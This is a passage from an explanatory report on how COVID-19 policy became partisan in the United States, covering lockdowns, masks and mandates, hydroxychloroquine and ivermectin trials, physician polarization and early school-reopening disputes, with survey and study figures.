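*When can individual partisanship be tempered?* (Canes-Wrone, Rothwell and Makridis, 2026) covers the longest period, using Gallup surveys that questioned many of the same people repeatedly. The partisan gap in the share of people mostly isolating from those outside their household grew from 6 points in March 2020 to 26 in March 2021. By September 2021 it had returned to about its original size, mainly because Democrats stopped isolating as vaccines became available. *Pandemic Politics* (Sommer and Rappel-Kroyzer, 2021) found instead that partisan differences in county-level movement faded between March and August 2020.

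### The case against long lockdowns

By mid-April the closures and the epidemic together had cost at least 22 million Americans their jobs. The burden was uneven, since office workers could stay home on full pay while cooks lost their jobs and warehouse workers kept working at the risk of infection. UC Davis' *Social Distancing Varies by Income in U.S* describes phone data showing that people in wealthy areas had moved around the most before the pandemic and people in poor areas the least, and that this order had now reversed.

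The best-known statement of this case is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 4, 2020, by Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard. They argued that lockdowns were causing missed cancer screenings, fewer childhood vaccinations and worse mental health, and that the young and the working class were harmed most. Because older people were much more likely to die from the virus, they proposed "focused protection." Society would shield vulnerable people while everyone else lived normally, until infection had made enough people immune to stop the virus from spreading widely.

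Later that month a group of researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum. The memorandum argued that no country could isolate its vulnerable people while the virus spread freely, since many of them live with younger relatives or depend on carers, and that no one knew how long immunity would last. The case for delay grew stronger in December, when the first vaccine became available, because a person who had avoided infection that autumn had a good chance of being vaccinated before being exposed to the virus. But most statewide stay-at-home orders had ended by the summer, and the declaration's complaints about closed schools and postponed medical care did not depend on its plan for reaching immunity.

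The dispute quickly became political. The three academics met Trump's health secretary the day after they signed. Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), called them "fringe epidemiologists" in an email to colleagues and asked for a "devastating" published rebuttal. Bhattacharya became NIH director under Trump in 2025.

### Whether the orders worked

Stay-at-home orders increased social distancing, which slowed the growth in cases. *The Politics of Pandemics* estimated these effects by comparing states that issued orders with weighted combinations of other states that had followed similar trends. It is less clear how much the orders added to what people were already doing. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, 2020) compared businesses on either side of borders where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points,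 but legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. This weakens arguments on both sides, since it suggests that the orders caused only a small part of both the economic damage and the reduction in contact.

Later reviews disagree. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded in 2023 that transmission had repeatedly fallen after stay-at-home orders and limits on gatherings, and that stricter measures had larger effects. It did not weigh the economic or social harms of these measures. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reviewed studies of deaths and estimated that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 mortality by 0.2%, a figure they later revised to 3.2%. Critics objected that the economists had excluded epidemiological models and given a few studies most of the weight.

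The reviews partly address different questions. Herby and colleagues compared lockdowns with a policy of recommendations alone, under which many people would have stayed home anyway. Much of the research behind the Royal Society's conclusion cannot separate the effect of the orders from the effects of voluntary caution or of other measures that began in the same week. The orders probably reduced infections in spring 2020, but by less than the total fall in contact suggests. The evidence for keeping them in place for months is weaker.

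### The June 2020 protest letter

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on May 25, millions of people joined protests against racism and police violence. Infectious disease specialists at the University of Washington drafted an open letter supporting the protests as "vital to the national public health," and more than 1,200 health professionals and others signed it. The letter called racism a lethal health problem that predated the virus. It recommended masks and distancing, and asked the police not to use tear gas. It also said this support did not extend to other gatherings, particularly protests against stay-at-home orders, and it linked those protests to white nationalism.

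The signatories argued coherently that the protests might prevent more deaths than they caused. But they had no estimate of either number, and their training gave them no special authority to decide which cause justified the risk. People who had missed funerals or closed their churches on expert advice could reasonably feel that the rule depended on the crowd's politics.

The protests do not seem to have caused the surge in cases that some feared. *Black Lives Matter Protests, Social Distancing, and COVID-19* (Dhaval Dave and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 300 large cities and found no sign that cases grew faster where people had protested, partly because other residents stayed home more. This supports the signatories' judgment that the risk was tolerable. It also suggests that outdoor protests against the lockdowns were less dangerous than many experts had warned.

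Little direct evidence supports critics' frequent claim that the letter was a turning point in trust. Republicans' trust in health agencies fell during 2020, but those months also included Trump's quarrels with his own health officials and disputes over masks and drugs, so the letter's effect can't be isolated. The closest experimental evidence comes from Floyd Zhang (2023), *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, which showed some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden. Trump supporters who saw this trusted the journal much less and were less willing to read its information about COVID-19, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. The letter may have had a similar effect on those who heard of it, though it endorsed a protest movement rather than a candidate.

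## Masks

Few Americans wore masks in public before 2020, and neither party had a position on them. By the summer of 2020, many people saw whether a stranger wore a mask as a clue to how that person voted. Mask-wearing had become an *identity marker*, a visible act or stated belief that signals which political side a person is on.

### The advice and its reversal

In February and March 2020, federal officials told healthy people not to wear masks. On February 29, Surgeon General Jerome Adams posted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" (10News, 2020). He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, and that a shortage among health workers would put everyone at risk. The CDC advised masks only for people with symptoms and their caregivers. Officials also said that masks would probably do healthy people more harm than good (WGBH, 2020).

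Adams's post didn't explain why nurses needed masks if masks did nothing for shoppers, and many people saw a contradiction. Both claims can be true, since nurses spend hours close to infected patients and are trained to fit a mask tightly. In June Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said that fear of a shortage had influenced the early advice.

On April 3 the CDC recommended that everyone wear cloth face coverings in places where it was hard to keep a distance. Adams attributed the change to new evidence that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, Good Morning America (2020) reported. Trump announced the advice himself. In his opening remarks he called it voluntary five times and said, "I don't think I'm going to be doing it," according to the White House transcript. He also said that masks would probably do some good. So Republicans heard the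 recommendation together with the president's reluctance to follow it.

Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020) describes how Adams's earlier advice against public mask-wearing was still spreading online in April and May, after he had changed his mind. Critics of the health agencies cited the reversal for years.

### How the candidates gave masks a political meaning

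Mask use at first rose quickly in both parties. Masks became more political in May and June, when the two presidential candidates behaved differently in front of cameras. On May 21 Trump wore a mask for part of a tour of a Ford factory in Michigan but took it off before meeting reporters, saying he didn't want to give the press the pleasure of seeing it. Four days later Joe Biden wore a black mask to a Memorial Day ceremony, his first public appearance in more than two months. Trump shared a post that mocked the picture, and Biden called him a fool. In June Trump told *The Wall Street Journal* that some people wore masks to show they disapproved of him.

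Some Republicans tried to keep masks from becoming partisan. Governor Doug Burgum of North Dakota, close to tears at a briefing in May, asked residents not to treat a mask as a sign of someone's party. By late June, Vice President Mike Pence, the Senate leader Mitch McConnell and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas were all urging people to wear one, according to Gallup's *More Mask Use, Worry About Lack of Social Distancing in U.S.*

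### The partisan gap from 2020 to 2024

In April 2020, the size of the partisan gap on masks depended on the question asked. The COVID States Project found a gap of 13 points (64% to 51%). A survey by the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Democracy Fund found the same gap at much higher levels (92% to 79%), according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2020). Gallup found a gap of 23 points.

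Gallup and the Pew Research Center each repeated a question long enough to show the later changes. Gallup asked whether people had worn a mask outside the home in the past seven days. Its figures here run to *Social Distancing at Low Point on Pandemic Anniversary* (2022). Pew asked whether people had worn a mask in stores all or most of the time in the past month. Its figures come from *More Americans say they are regularly wearing masks in stores* (2020) and Tyson, Lipka and Deane's *5 Years Later* (2025).

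| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, June 22–28, 2020 | 98% | 66% | 32 points |
| Gallup, July 20–August 2, 2020 | 99% | 80% | 19 points |
| Gallup, February 15–23, 2022 | 91% | 41% | 50 points |
| Pew, June 4–10, 2020 | 76% | 53% | 23 points |
| Pew, August 3–16, 2020 | 92% | 76% | 16 points |
| Pew, May 2–8, 2022 | 42% | 14% | 28 points |
| Pew, October 21–27, 2024 | 6% | 2% | 4 points |

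The gap in mask wearing between Democrats and Republicans reached 32 points in late June 2020 because almost every Democrat was wearing a mask, while the share of Republicans had fallen from 71% to 66% during the month. Gallup's question understates the difference, because people could answer yes after one trip to a store that required masks. When Gallup asked how often people wore a mask outside the home, 61% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans said always, and 27% of Republicans said never.

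Over the next five weeks the gap shrank by 13 points, almost entirely because more Republicans wore masks. Trump had changed his position. He said in a television interview on July 1 that he was "all for masks", first wore one in front of the press on July 11, at a military hospital, and called masks patriotic on July 20. But the virus was also surging across the South and Southwest, and several Republican governors had ordered people to wear masks.

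In a study described by PsyPost, a researcher named Konechni tried to isolate the effect of the Lone Ranger interview. He or she used a survey that had questioned about 5,000 people repeatedly since April, and compared changes among those who answered just before the interview with changes among those who answered just after. Republicans became 5 percentage points more likely to wear a mask, which closed roughly 40 percent of the partisan gap in that survey. Their beliefs about whether masks worked did not change, so a cue from a leader can apparently change what people do without persuading them of the reason for it.

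The timing makes this result less certain. Abbott ordered most Texans to wear masks on July 2, the day after the interview, and news of the surge was getting worse all week. Either could have contributed to the result. Nearly all Democrats already wore masks, so their rate could hardly rise, and Konechni's finding of no change among them does little to rule out these explanations.

Trump supported masks only briefly. At the first presidential debate, on September 29, he mocked the size of Biden's mask. On October 5 he returned from the hospital after treatment for COVID-19 and took off his mask on a White House balcony.

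The widest gap in the table came in 2022, when vaccines were available and Republicans had stopped wearing masks well before Democrats. In May 2021 CDC told vaccinated people that they could go without masks, and in July it asked them to wear masks indoors again where the virus was spreading quickly. The share of adults who regularly wore one in stores fell from 88% in February to 53% in August, KEYT reported, and Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in frequent mask wearing among Republicans since February* (2021) shows that much of the fall was among Republicans. By late 2024 hardly anyone in either party wore a mask regularly, but Tyson and colleagues found that 60% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans still thought it very or extremely important for people with cold symptoms to wear one in a crowd.

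### Governors and mandates

There was no national mandate for stores and other public places, so governors decided whether to require masks. *Governor Partisanship Explains the Adoption of Statewide Mask Mandates* (Adolph, Amano and colleagues, 2021) records every statewide order in 2020 that required masks in most indoor public places. Eleven states issued one by the end of May and another 22 between mid-June and early August. The twelve states with no such order at the end of the year all had Republican governors.

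Republican states might simply have had fewer deaths or more conservative residents. The political scientists therefore used a Cox model, which estimates how likely a state that hasn't yet acted is to act on a given day:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × Democratic governor + β₂ × log of recent deaths + β₃ × liberalism of residents)

Here h(t) is the rate at which states adopt a mandate on day t, and h₀(t) is the rate when the other terms are zero. The ratio of the adoption rate in a state with a Democratic governor to the rate in an otherwise similar state with a Republican one is exp(β₁), which was estimated at 6.83 (95% confidence interval 2.87 to 16.26). Having a Republican governor delayed a mandate by an average of 98 days. Having a fairly low death rate rather than a fairly high one delayed it by 38 days, and having fairly conservative residents rather than fairly liberal ones delayed it by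 26 days.

In September 2020 the University of Washington (2020) announced an earlier estimate from the same team, that Republican governors delayed mask mandates by only 30 days. The published study ran to the end of December, and its estimate is probably higher largely because some states never acted. By either estimate, governors seem to have responded more to party than to deaths. Adolph and colleagues suspect that Republican governors feared their own voters, for whom opposing masks had become a test of loyalty. They did not test this idea, and it leaves open whether Trump created that pressure or followed it.

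Some governors later moved from requiring masks to forbidding others to require them. Abbott ended the Texas mandate in March 2021 and soon barred cities and school districts from imposing their own. Republican voters were divided over such bans. Navigator Research's *Americans Broadly Oppose Governors Prohibiting Mask Mandates* (2021) found that in August 68% of unvaccinated Republicans sided with the governors, but only 46% of vaccinated Republicans did. The politics site The Postrider found that by January 2022 every state with a mandate had a Democratic governor and legislature. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) found a similar division among school districts that year. Most districts in counties that had voted for Biden required masks even when the virus was receding, while most in Trump counties left them optional even at the height of the winter wave.

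Mask mandates could divide people more than masks did. After a federal judge struck down the mandate for planes and public transportation in April 2022, Pew Research Center's *57% of Americans say masks should be required on airplanes* (2022) found that 80% of Democrats still wanted such a rule and 71% of Republicans did not. But in the same survey, 53% of Republicans said they would probably wear a mask in public if they had a cold or the flu.

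### Masks as a signal to strangers

A mask is easier to turn into an identity marker than most precautions because strangers can see it, unlike handwashing or a canceled dinner. Voters were already judging one another by whether they wore one in July 2020. Navigator Research's *Revisiting the Mask Debate* (2020) found that more people were describing themselves as "pro-mask" and calling those who didn't wear one "selfish."

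Nattavudh Powdthavee and colleagues (2021), in *When face masks signal social identity*, tested whether Americans treated masks as a sign of group membership. They had 615 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each gains by betraying the other. When players knew nothing about their partner's use of masks, mask wearers and non-wearers cooperated about equally often. When they did know, each group favored its own. Non-wearers were 23 percentage points less likely than wearers to cooperate with a partner who wore a mask, and 26 points more likely to cooperate with one who did not. The experiment does not show how the groups formed, since the researchers could not assign people to be wearers or non-wearers.

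Rules can affect how strong this signal is. In Germany, Cornelia Betsch and colleagues (2020) found that people considered a voluntary policy less fair than a mandatory one and expected it to cause more stigma. Wearing a mask by choice shows what a person thinks, which a rule that almost everyone obeys would hide. The United States had the conditions for the strongest signal because the president declined to follow the mask recommendation and rules varied by state and county.

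However, visibility cannot be the main reason for the partisan gap, because in the second week of June 2020 Gallup found a larger gap in social distancing (40 points), which strangers can't easily observe, than in mask wearing (about 30 points). The news people followed may matter as much. Among independents who mostly followed liberal outlets, the share wearing masks rose from 64% to 92% between April and June. Among those who mostly followed conservative outlets, it stayed near 55%. People choose their news, so these outlets did not necessarily cause the difference.

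### Whether masks work

Laboratory tests leave little doubt that a good mask blocks some of the particles that carry the virus. It is harder to establish how much infection falls when ordinary people wear masks of mixed quality for part of the day. Several randomized trials tested this during the pandemic, and the two that Americans argued about most took place in Denmark and Bangladesh.

The Danish trial, DANMASK-19, assigned about 6,000 adults to two groups in spring 2020. One group received surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home, and the other received neither. After a month, 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the other group had been infected. The difference could easily be chance, because the results were consistent with anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 23% increase. Fewer than half of the mask group said they had worn masks exactly as instructed. The trial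 measured only whether masks protect the wearer, but the CDC's main argument for masks in April 2020 was that they protect other people.

The trial in Bangladesh, by Jason Abaluck and colleagues, could detect both effects because it assigned whole villages. It covered 600 villages with more than 340,000 adults between November 2020 and April 2021. In half of them, staff handed out free masks, recruited local leaders to wear them and reminded people in the street to wear theirs. Mask wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. In villages that received surgical masks, these infections fell by 11% overall and by 35% among people over 60. The effect of cloth masks was too small to distinguish from chance.

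Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht pointed out that the staff knew which villages were receiving masks and enrolled noticeably more people in them. Both groups had almost the same number of confirmed infections (1,086 with masks and 1,106 without), so the lower rate comes mostly from the larger number of people enrolled. If the additional people were healthier than average, the true effect is smaller than reported.

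In January 2023 Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, published an updated review by Tom Jefferson and colleagues that combined these trials with older ones, mostly about influenza. It concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to how many people get a flu-like or COVID-like illness. The estimated reduction was 5%, with a plausible range from a 16% reduction to a 9% increase. Jefferson went further in an interview and said there was no evidence that masks made any difference. The columnist Bret Stephens wrote in *The New York Times* that mask mandates had done nothing.

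In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called "masks don't work" an "inaccurate and misleading" reading of the review. She said it had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. Supporters of masks treated her statement as a retraction, which it was not, and Jefferson objected to the statement. Soares-Weiser was right that a trial in which many people don't wear their masks shows little about those who do. But the review's own wording was stronger than "inconclusive", so the skeptics had some basis for their reading.

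Supporters of masks exaggerated too. Robert Redfield, Trump's CDC director, told senators in September 2020 that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine, and Trump said the same day that Redfield was mistaken. Redfield's successor, Rochelle Walensky, claimed in November 2021 that masks could cut the chance of infection by more than 80%. No randomized trial of masks in the community had found an effect nearly that large. Taken together, the trials suggest that promoting masks has a small benefit at best, though someone who always wears a tight-fitting, high-grade mask probably gains more.

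### Whether mandates work

Stephens's claim about mandates did not follow from the Cochrane review, because none of the review's trials tested a legal requirement. A mandate helps only if it makes more people wear masks where they would otherwise infect each other. Masks could therefore work even if mandates achieve little, especially where most people already wear masks or nobody enforces the rule.

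The evidence on mask mandates comes from comparing places before and after a mandate took effect. A CDC study by Gery Guy and colleagues (2021) found that daily growth in cases was 0.5 percentage points lower in the first 20 days after a county came under a state mandate, and 1.8 points lower after 80 to 100 days. But governors tended to issue mandates during surges, when frightened residents were also staying home and cases might soon have fallen anyway.

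Gavin Leech and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem by measuring mask wearing directly, using about 20 million survey responses from 92 regions worldwide. They estimated that the average level of mask wearing reduced transmission by 19%. They also found that so many people wore masks voluntarily that the effect of a mandate was a poor guide to the effect of masks. American figures from summer 2020 fit this. Pew Research Center found that regular mask wearing in the Mountain states rose from 52% to 85% between June and August, even though two of the region's eight states, Arizona and Idaho, never issued a statewide mandate. Local orders, store rules and fear of the outbreak probably contributed.

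## Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin

Drugs also became a partisan issue, even though taking a pill is less visible to strangers than wearing a mask. Many conservatives came to believe in hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, two old medicines that failed against COVID-19 in large trials. Hydroxychloroquine treats malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Ivermectin kills parasites, and its discovery earned a Nobel Prize. Both drugs are cheap and generally safe at their usual doses, so it was easy to argue that patients had little to lose by trying them.

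### How hydroxychloroquine became Trump's drug

The idea had some scientific basis. Triggle and MacDonald recount in *COVID-19 and a Tale of Three Drugs* (2025) that researchers found in 2005 that chloroquine, a close relative of hydroxychloroquine, acted against the original SARS virus in cell cultures. On March 17, 2020, Philippe Gautret, Didier Raoult and colleagues in Marseille published a study of 36 COVID-19 patients after one day of review. They reported that the virus disappeared faster from the 20 who took hydroxychloroquine.

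The study was very weak because the researchers had not assigned the treatment at random and had left six treated patients out of the analysis, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. A later reviewer wrote that the results did not justify "any conclusion at all" (Retraction Watch, 2020). The journal did not retract the paper until December 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

Conservative media had picked up the idea before the study came out. *Expert Credibility and Sentiment in Infodemiology of Hydroxychloroquine's Efficacy* traces it from a conservative author's tweet on March 9 to Fox News, where Laura Ingraham discussed the drug with Anthony Fauci on March 16 and Tucker Carlson interviewed one of its promoters on March 18. On March 19 Trump called it a potential "game changer." The drug had already had several days of attention on the right, but Trump's cue reached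 far more people. In the week of March 15–21, pharmacies filled about 21 times as many prescriptions for the two malaria drugs as in 2019, according to figures in Axios' *Medical journal retracts study that fueled hydroxychloroquine concerns* (2020).

On March 28 the FDA authorized doctors to give the drugs from the national stockpile to hospitalized patients who could not join a trial. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* notes that critics accused the agency of giving in to Trump. Rick Bright, who led the federal office that had requested the authorization, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pressed him to make the drugs widely available. In May Trump said he was taking hydroxychloroquine.

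### The trials and the Surgisphere retraction

The most informative test of hydroxychloroquine was RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to different treatments. *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review of the early research, reports that 27.0% of the 1,561 patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who received usual care. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial made a worthwhile benefit unlikely. The FDA revoked its authorization of the drug on June 15. Its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* cites a large randomized trial and the risk of heart problems.

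Supporters replied that doctors had to give hydroxychloroquine early, before patients needed a hospital. RECOVERY could not test that claim because its patients were already in hospital, and there is less evidence on early treatment. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* reported that, among people treated outside hospitals, 7 of 190 who took the drug were hospitalized or died, compared with 6 of 194 who did not take it. The median recovery time was seven days with the drug and nine days without it. But patients knew what they were taking and reported their own recovery, so their expectations may have produced some or all of this difference.

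A scandal two weeks before the revocation gave Trump's supporters a reason to distrust his critics. On May 22 *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The data, supplied by a small American company called Surgisphere, purportedly covered 96,000 patients on six continents. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused its tests of the drug within days. More than 180 scientists then signed a letter about inconsistencies in the data, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Major Study That Raised Concerns About Hydroxychloroquine Has Been Retracted*. Surgisphere refused to release its full data to independent reviewers, and on June 4 three of the paper's four authors retracted it.

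The conservative outlet TheBlaze headlined the story *Trump critics used major study on hydroxychloroquine to attack him*. Some critics had trusted a far-fetched dataset, which looks like motivated reasoning. *The Lancet*'s editor, Richard Horton, had also published editorials against Trump. But WORLD's *Troubling retractions* points out that politics cannot explain why *The New England Journal of Medicine* accepted another Surgisphere paper, on ordinary blood-pressure drugs. That journal retracted its paper the same day as *The Lancet*.

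The retraction gave people some reason to doubt the next negative report on hydroxychloroquine, although it was not evidence that the drug worked. They had just learned that a leading journal had published unverifiable data against a drug the president had promoted. RECOVERY's leaders announced their negative result the next day, June 5. The scandal also slowed research that could have settled whether the drug worked. Researchers at MORU, a tropical medicine unit linked to Oxford University, called the Surgisphere papers "extremely damaging" to trials of the drug around the world.

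In late July Trump shared a video of a group of doctors promoting hydroxychloroquine, and social media companies removed it. By then people were also arguing about whether experts and technology companies were suppressing a cure.

### Ivermectin

Interest in ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment began with an Australian laboratory study in April 2020, which found that the drug stopped the virus from multiplying in cell cultures. But most ivermectin in the blood binds to proteins, and only the unbound part can enter cells. Triggle and MacDonald cite a calculation that even at more than ten times the usual dose, the unbound amount would be too small to act against the virus.

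Several studies in patients then appeared to show that ivermectin had large benefits. A third paper based on Surgisphere's data, posted online without peer review, reported that the drug sharply reduced deaths. The paper encouraged several Latin American governments to authorize ivermectin, according to MyJoyOnline. Surgisphere's data also helped to discredit hydroxychloroquine. In November 2020 an Egyptian team claimed that ivermectin was 90% effective. The website hosting the team's paper withdrew it the following July, after a medical student in London found copied text and patient records that seemed to repeat. In the meantime, Pierre Kory, an intensive care doctor, had praised the drug before a Senate committee chaired by Ron Johnson, a Republican.

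Not all the favorable ivermectin results were fraudulent. Avi Bitterman and colleagues (2022) found that the trials with the best results came from places where many people carry an intestinal worm called *Strongyloides*. Steroids, a standard treatment for severe COVID-19, can make this infection deadly, and ivermectin kills the worm. Some patients in those trials may have survived because ivermectin treated their worm infection.

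Results from larger and better trials came out in 2022 and 2023. TOGETHER took place in Brazil, and participants in the American trial ACTIV-6 received pills by mail at home. CIDRAP's *Ivermectin futile for mild to moderate COVID-19, study finds* describes a trial in Malaysian hospitals.

| Trial | Patients | Outcome | Ivermectin | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 490 | Developed severe disease | 21.6% | 17.3% |
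| TOGETHER | 1,358 | Hospital admission or long emergency visit | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| ACTIV-6, three days of treatment | 1,591 | Median time to recovery | 12 days | 13 days |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose for six days | 1,206 | Median time to recovery | 11 days | 11 days |

Chance could explain every difference in the table. In the Malaysian trial, 3 patients died in the ivermectin group and 10 in the other. Supporters of ivermectin sometimes cite this gap, but it is also within the range of chance, and the larger trials did not confirm it.

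Trump never campaigned for ivermectin as he had for hydroxychloroquine. Its best-known advocates were dissident doctors, Fox News hosts, a few Republican senators and the podcaster Joe Rogan. Once hydroxychloroquine had become a cause on the right, ivermectin could become one without Trump's help.

### The horse post and the state laws

In August 2021, the FDA posted a warning on Twitter that began, "You are not a horse. You are not a cow," while poison centers were receiving calls about people who had taken ivermectin made for livestock. The post was the agency's most widely read statement about the drug, and it angered many people who were taking human tablets on a doctor's prescription. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, as the FDA had noted when it revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization.

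Three doctors who prescribed ivermectin sued the FDA in 2022, arguing that it had interfered with the practice of medicine. A district judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it in September 2023, reasoning that the agency may inform the public but may not give medical advice. In March 2024 the FDA settled, agreeing to delete the horse post and similar ones and to retire a web page advising against using ivermectin for COVID-19. It admitted no wrongdoing and kept its view that the drug had not been shown to work. The doctors called the settlement a victory, though no court had considered whether ivermectin helps patients.

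Republican legislators meanwhile began making ivermectin easier to buy. In 2022 Tennessee let pharmacists sell it under a blanket prescription, so patients did not need to see a doctor. Arkansas and Idaho passed laws allowing over-the-counter sales in March and April 2025, and Louisiana followed, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed a similar law that August. One Democratic opponent, Representative John Bucy, said he believed in "medical freedom for adults" but wanted better labeling and protection for children, according to The Texas Tribune's *Bill making ivermectin an over-the-counter drug signed by Gov. Greg Abbott* (2025).

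The laws have not always changed much in practice. By June 2026, the Texas law was one of three Republican health priorities that had stalled in the courts or in state rulemaking (Langford 2026, *Three Texas health priorities have hit roadblocks*). But more than two dozen states have considered bills like Tennessee's, and in November 2026 the Ohio Senate passed one mostly along party lines (Kasler 2026, *Senate approves allowing Ohioans to get ivermectin without prescription*).

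By this time many buyers wanted ivermectin for something other than COVID-19. ABC News' *Tennessee pharmacies sell potent ivermectin, led by doctor who's taken 'bucketloads'* (2026) describes pharmacies that offer it for cancer and diabetes, and right-wing figures who recommended it after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Timothy Caulfield, who studies health misinformation at the University of Alberta, calls the drug an "ideological flag." People could hold on to it as a marker of identity whatever the COVID-19 trials found. Kelman and Pradhan's *TN Senator wants safeguards for prescription-free ivermectin* reports that the Tennessee Poison Center took more than 60 calls about possible ivermectin poisoning in 2025, the most since 2021.

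### Prescriptions and the county vote

In a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Michael Barnett and colleagues (2022) used the insurance claims of 18.5 million adults to study whether prescriptions for the two drugs varied with how counties voted. They divided counties into four groups by the Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote and compared new prescriptions in the most and least Republican groups. They adjusted for factors such as age, income, race, existing illnesses and local COVID-19 cases. CIDRAP gives the main figures as new prescriptions per 100,000 people.

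| Drug and period | Average in 2019 | Average in this period | Most Republican counties minus least Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, June–December 2020 | 20.0 | 42.0 | +42.4 |
| Ivermectin, December 2020 | 10.6 | 72.3 | +80.9 |

In 2019, prescribing of these drugs did not vary with how counties voted. In April 2020, during the first rush for hydroxychloroquine, the most Republican counties had 25.1 fewer new prescriptions per 100,000 people than the least Republican counties, perhaps because the early outbreaks were mostly in Democratic cities. The most Republican counties had higher rates only after June, when the FDA withdrew its authorization and the main trial found no benefit. Doctors in Democratic areas may have responded more to the evidence against the drug, which was strong by then.

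As a check, the researchers examined two drugs with similar ordinary uses that nobody had promoted for COVID-19. Prescriptions for these drugs did not vary with the 2020 vote, so differences in how often people saw doctors probably do not explain the pattern. The study cannot show who drove it. Republican patients may have asked for the drugs, their doctors may have believed in them, or a small number of willing doctors may have supplied many patients online.

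Politics accounted for only part of the demand. UCLA Health's *Ivermectin, hydroxychloroquine prescriptions during the COVID-19 pandemic soared far above pre-pandemic levels* reports nearly three million COVID-related prescriptions for the two drugs by mid-2023, at a cost of about $272 million. People aged 65 and over used them at three times the rate of younger adults.

### Doctors compared with the public

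Critical care physicians have the training to judge a drug trial, and they see what happens to patients who take the drug. If expertise protects people from partisanship, it should protect these physicians. In *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) analyzed responses from 410 critical care physicians, surveyed between April 2020 and April 2022, and 882 laypeople, surveyed in spring 2022. The physicians read about a severely ill COVID-19 patient, chose treatments and rated how well each one worked. The laypeople only rated the treatments. Both groups also answered questions about vaccines.

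The researchers measured ideology on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative) and estimated

belief = α + β × ideology + γ × controls

Belief here is the number of standard deviations between a person's answer and the average answer of political moderates. The controls include age, gender and the local Republican vote, and for physicians, their specialty and how they follow research. β is the change in belief associated with being one step further to the right politically.

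Physicians were clearly divided by ideology, though a little over a third less than laypeople. β averaged 0.129 for physicians and 0.204 for laypeople, which adds up to about 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations, respectively, over the six steps from very liberal to very conservative. Ideology predicted eight of the physicians' ten answers and all six of the laypeople's beliefs that the researchers tested.

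Conservative physicians were about five times as likely as their liberal and moderate colleagues to say they would give the patient hydroxychloroquine, but few in either group said they would. The effect size that Levin and colleagues report implies shares of roughly 10% and 2%.

Most of the difference between physicians and the public came from the left and center. Liberal and moderate physicians largely agreed with each other, while conservative physicians often differed from moderate physicians as much as conservative laypeople differed from moderate laypeople. The agreement between liberal and moderate physicians may partly reflect how the questions worked, because if hardly any moderate physician would prescribe a drug, liberal physicians cannot be much less willing.

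Levin and colleagues found that conservatives in both groups were far more likely to prefer Fox News, and that this preference predicted eight of the beliefs even among people with the same ideology. Controlling for cable news preferences reduced the association between ideology and those eight beliefs by 28% on average. The channels' own effect was probably no larger than this, since people choose which news they watch.

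To test whether people also judged the same evidence differently, the researchers gave everyone a summary of the TOGETHER trial. Half read that the drug was ivermectin and half that it was "GL-22," an invented name, but the results were identical. When the summary named ivermectin, conservatives and liberals disagreed more about how informative the study was, how rigorous its methods were and whether its authors were biased. Readers who were more conservative judged the study less favorably on all three.

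This is good evidence of motivated reasoning among the public, though it also has an innocent explanation. A person who has read many favorable reports about ivermectin has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts them, but no such reason to doubt a study of GL-22. The evidence is weaker for physicians, because naming the drug seemed to affect them less and the results were inconclusive when the researchers analyzed physicians separately.

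Medical training seems to reduce partisan influence without eliminating it. Levin and colleagues also found no sign that liberal and conservative physicians differed in how they followed research, so sending doctors more studies would probably not have closed the gap.

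## School closures

By March 25, 2020, every public school building in the United States had closed, according to the Center for American Progress. Large majorities of both parties agreed with the closures, but the parties disagreed on when children should go back. By the fall, the local vote for Trump was one of the best predictors of whether a district opened its classrooms. Because states test most children every year, researchers can estimate how much learning students lost because of the longer closures.

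### The summer of 2020

Parents were already divided by party over reopening schools before July 2020, when Trump demanded that schools reopen and many accounts say the partisan fight began. In a Gallup poll from May 25 to June 8, 82% of Republican parents and 33% of Democratic parents wanted their children in school full time that fall. Another 57% of Democratic parents wanted part-time attendance, so few in either party wanted to keep children at home all week. Trump may already have influenced these answers, since he had pressed for reopening all spring. On May 13 he said that Anthony Fauci's caution about schools was "not an acceptable answer."

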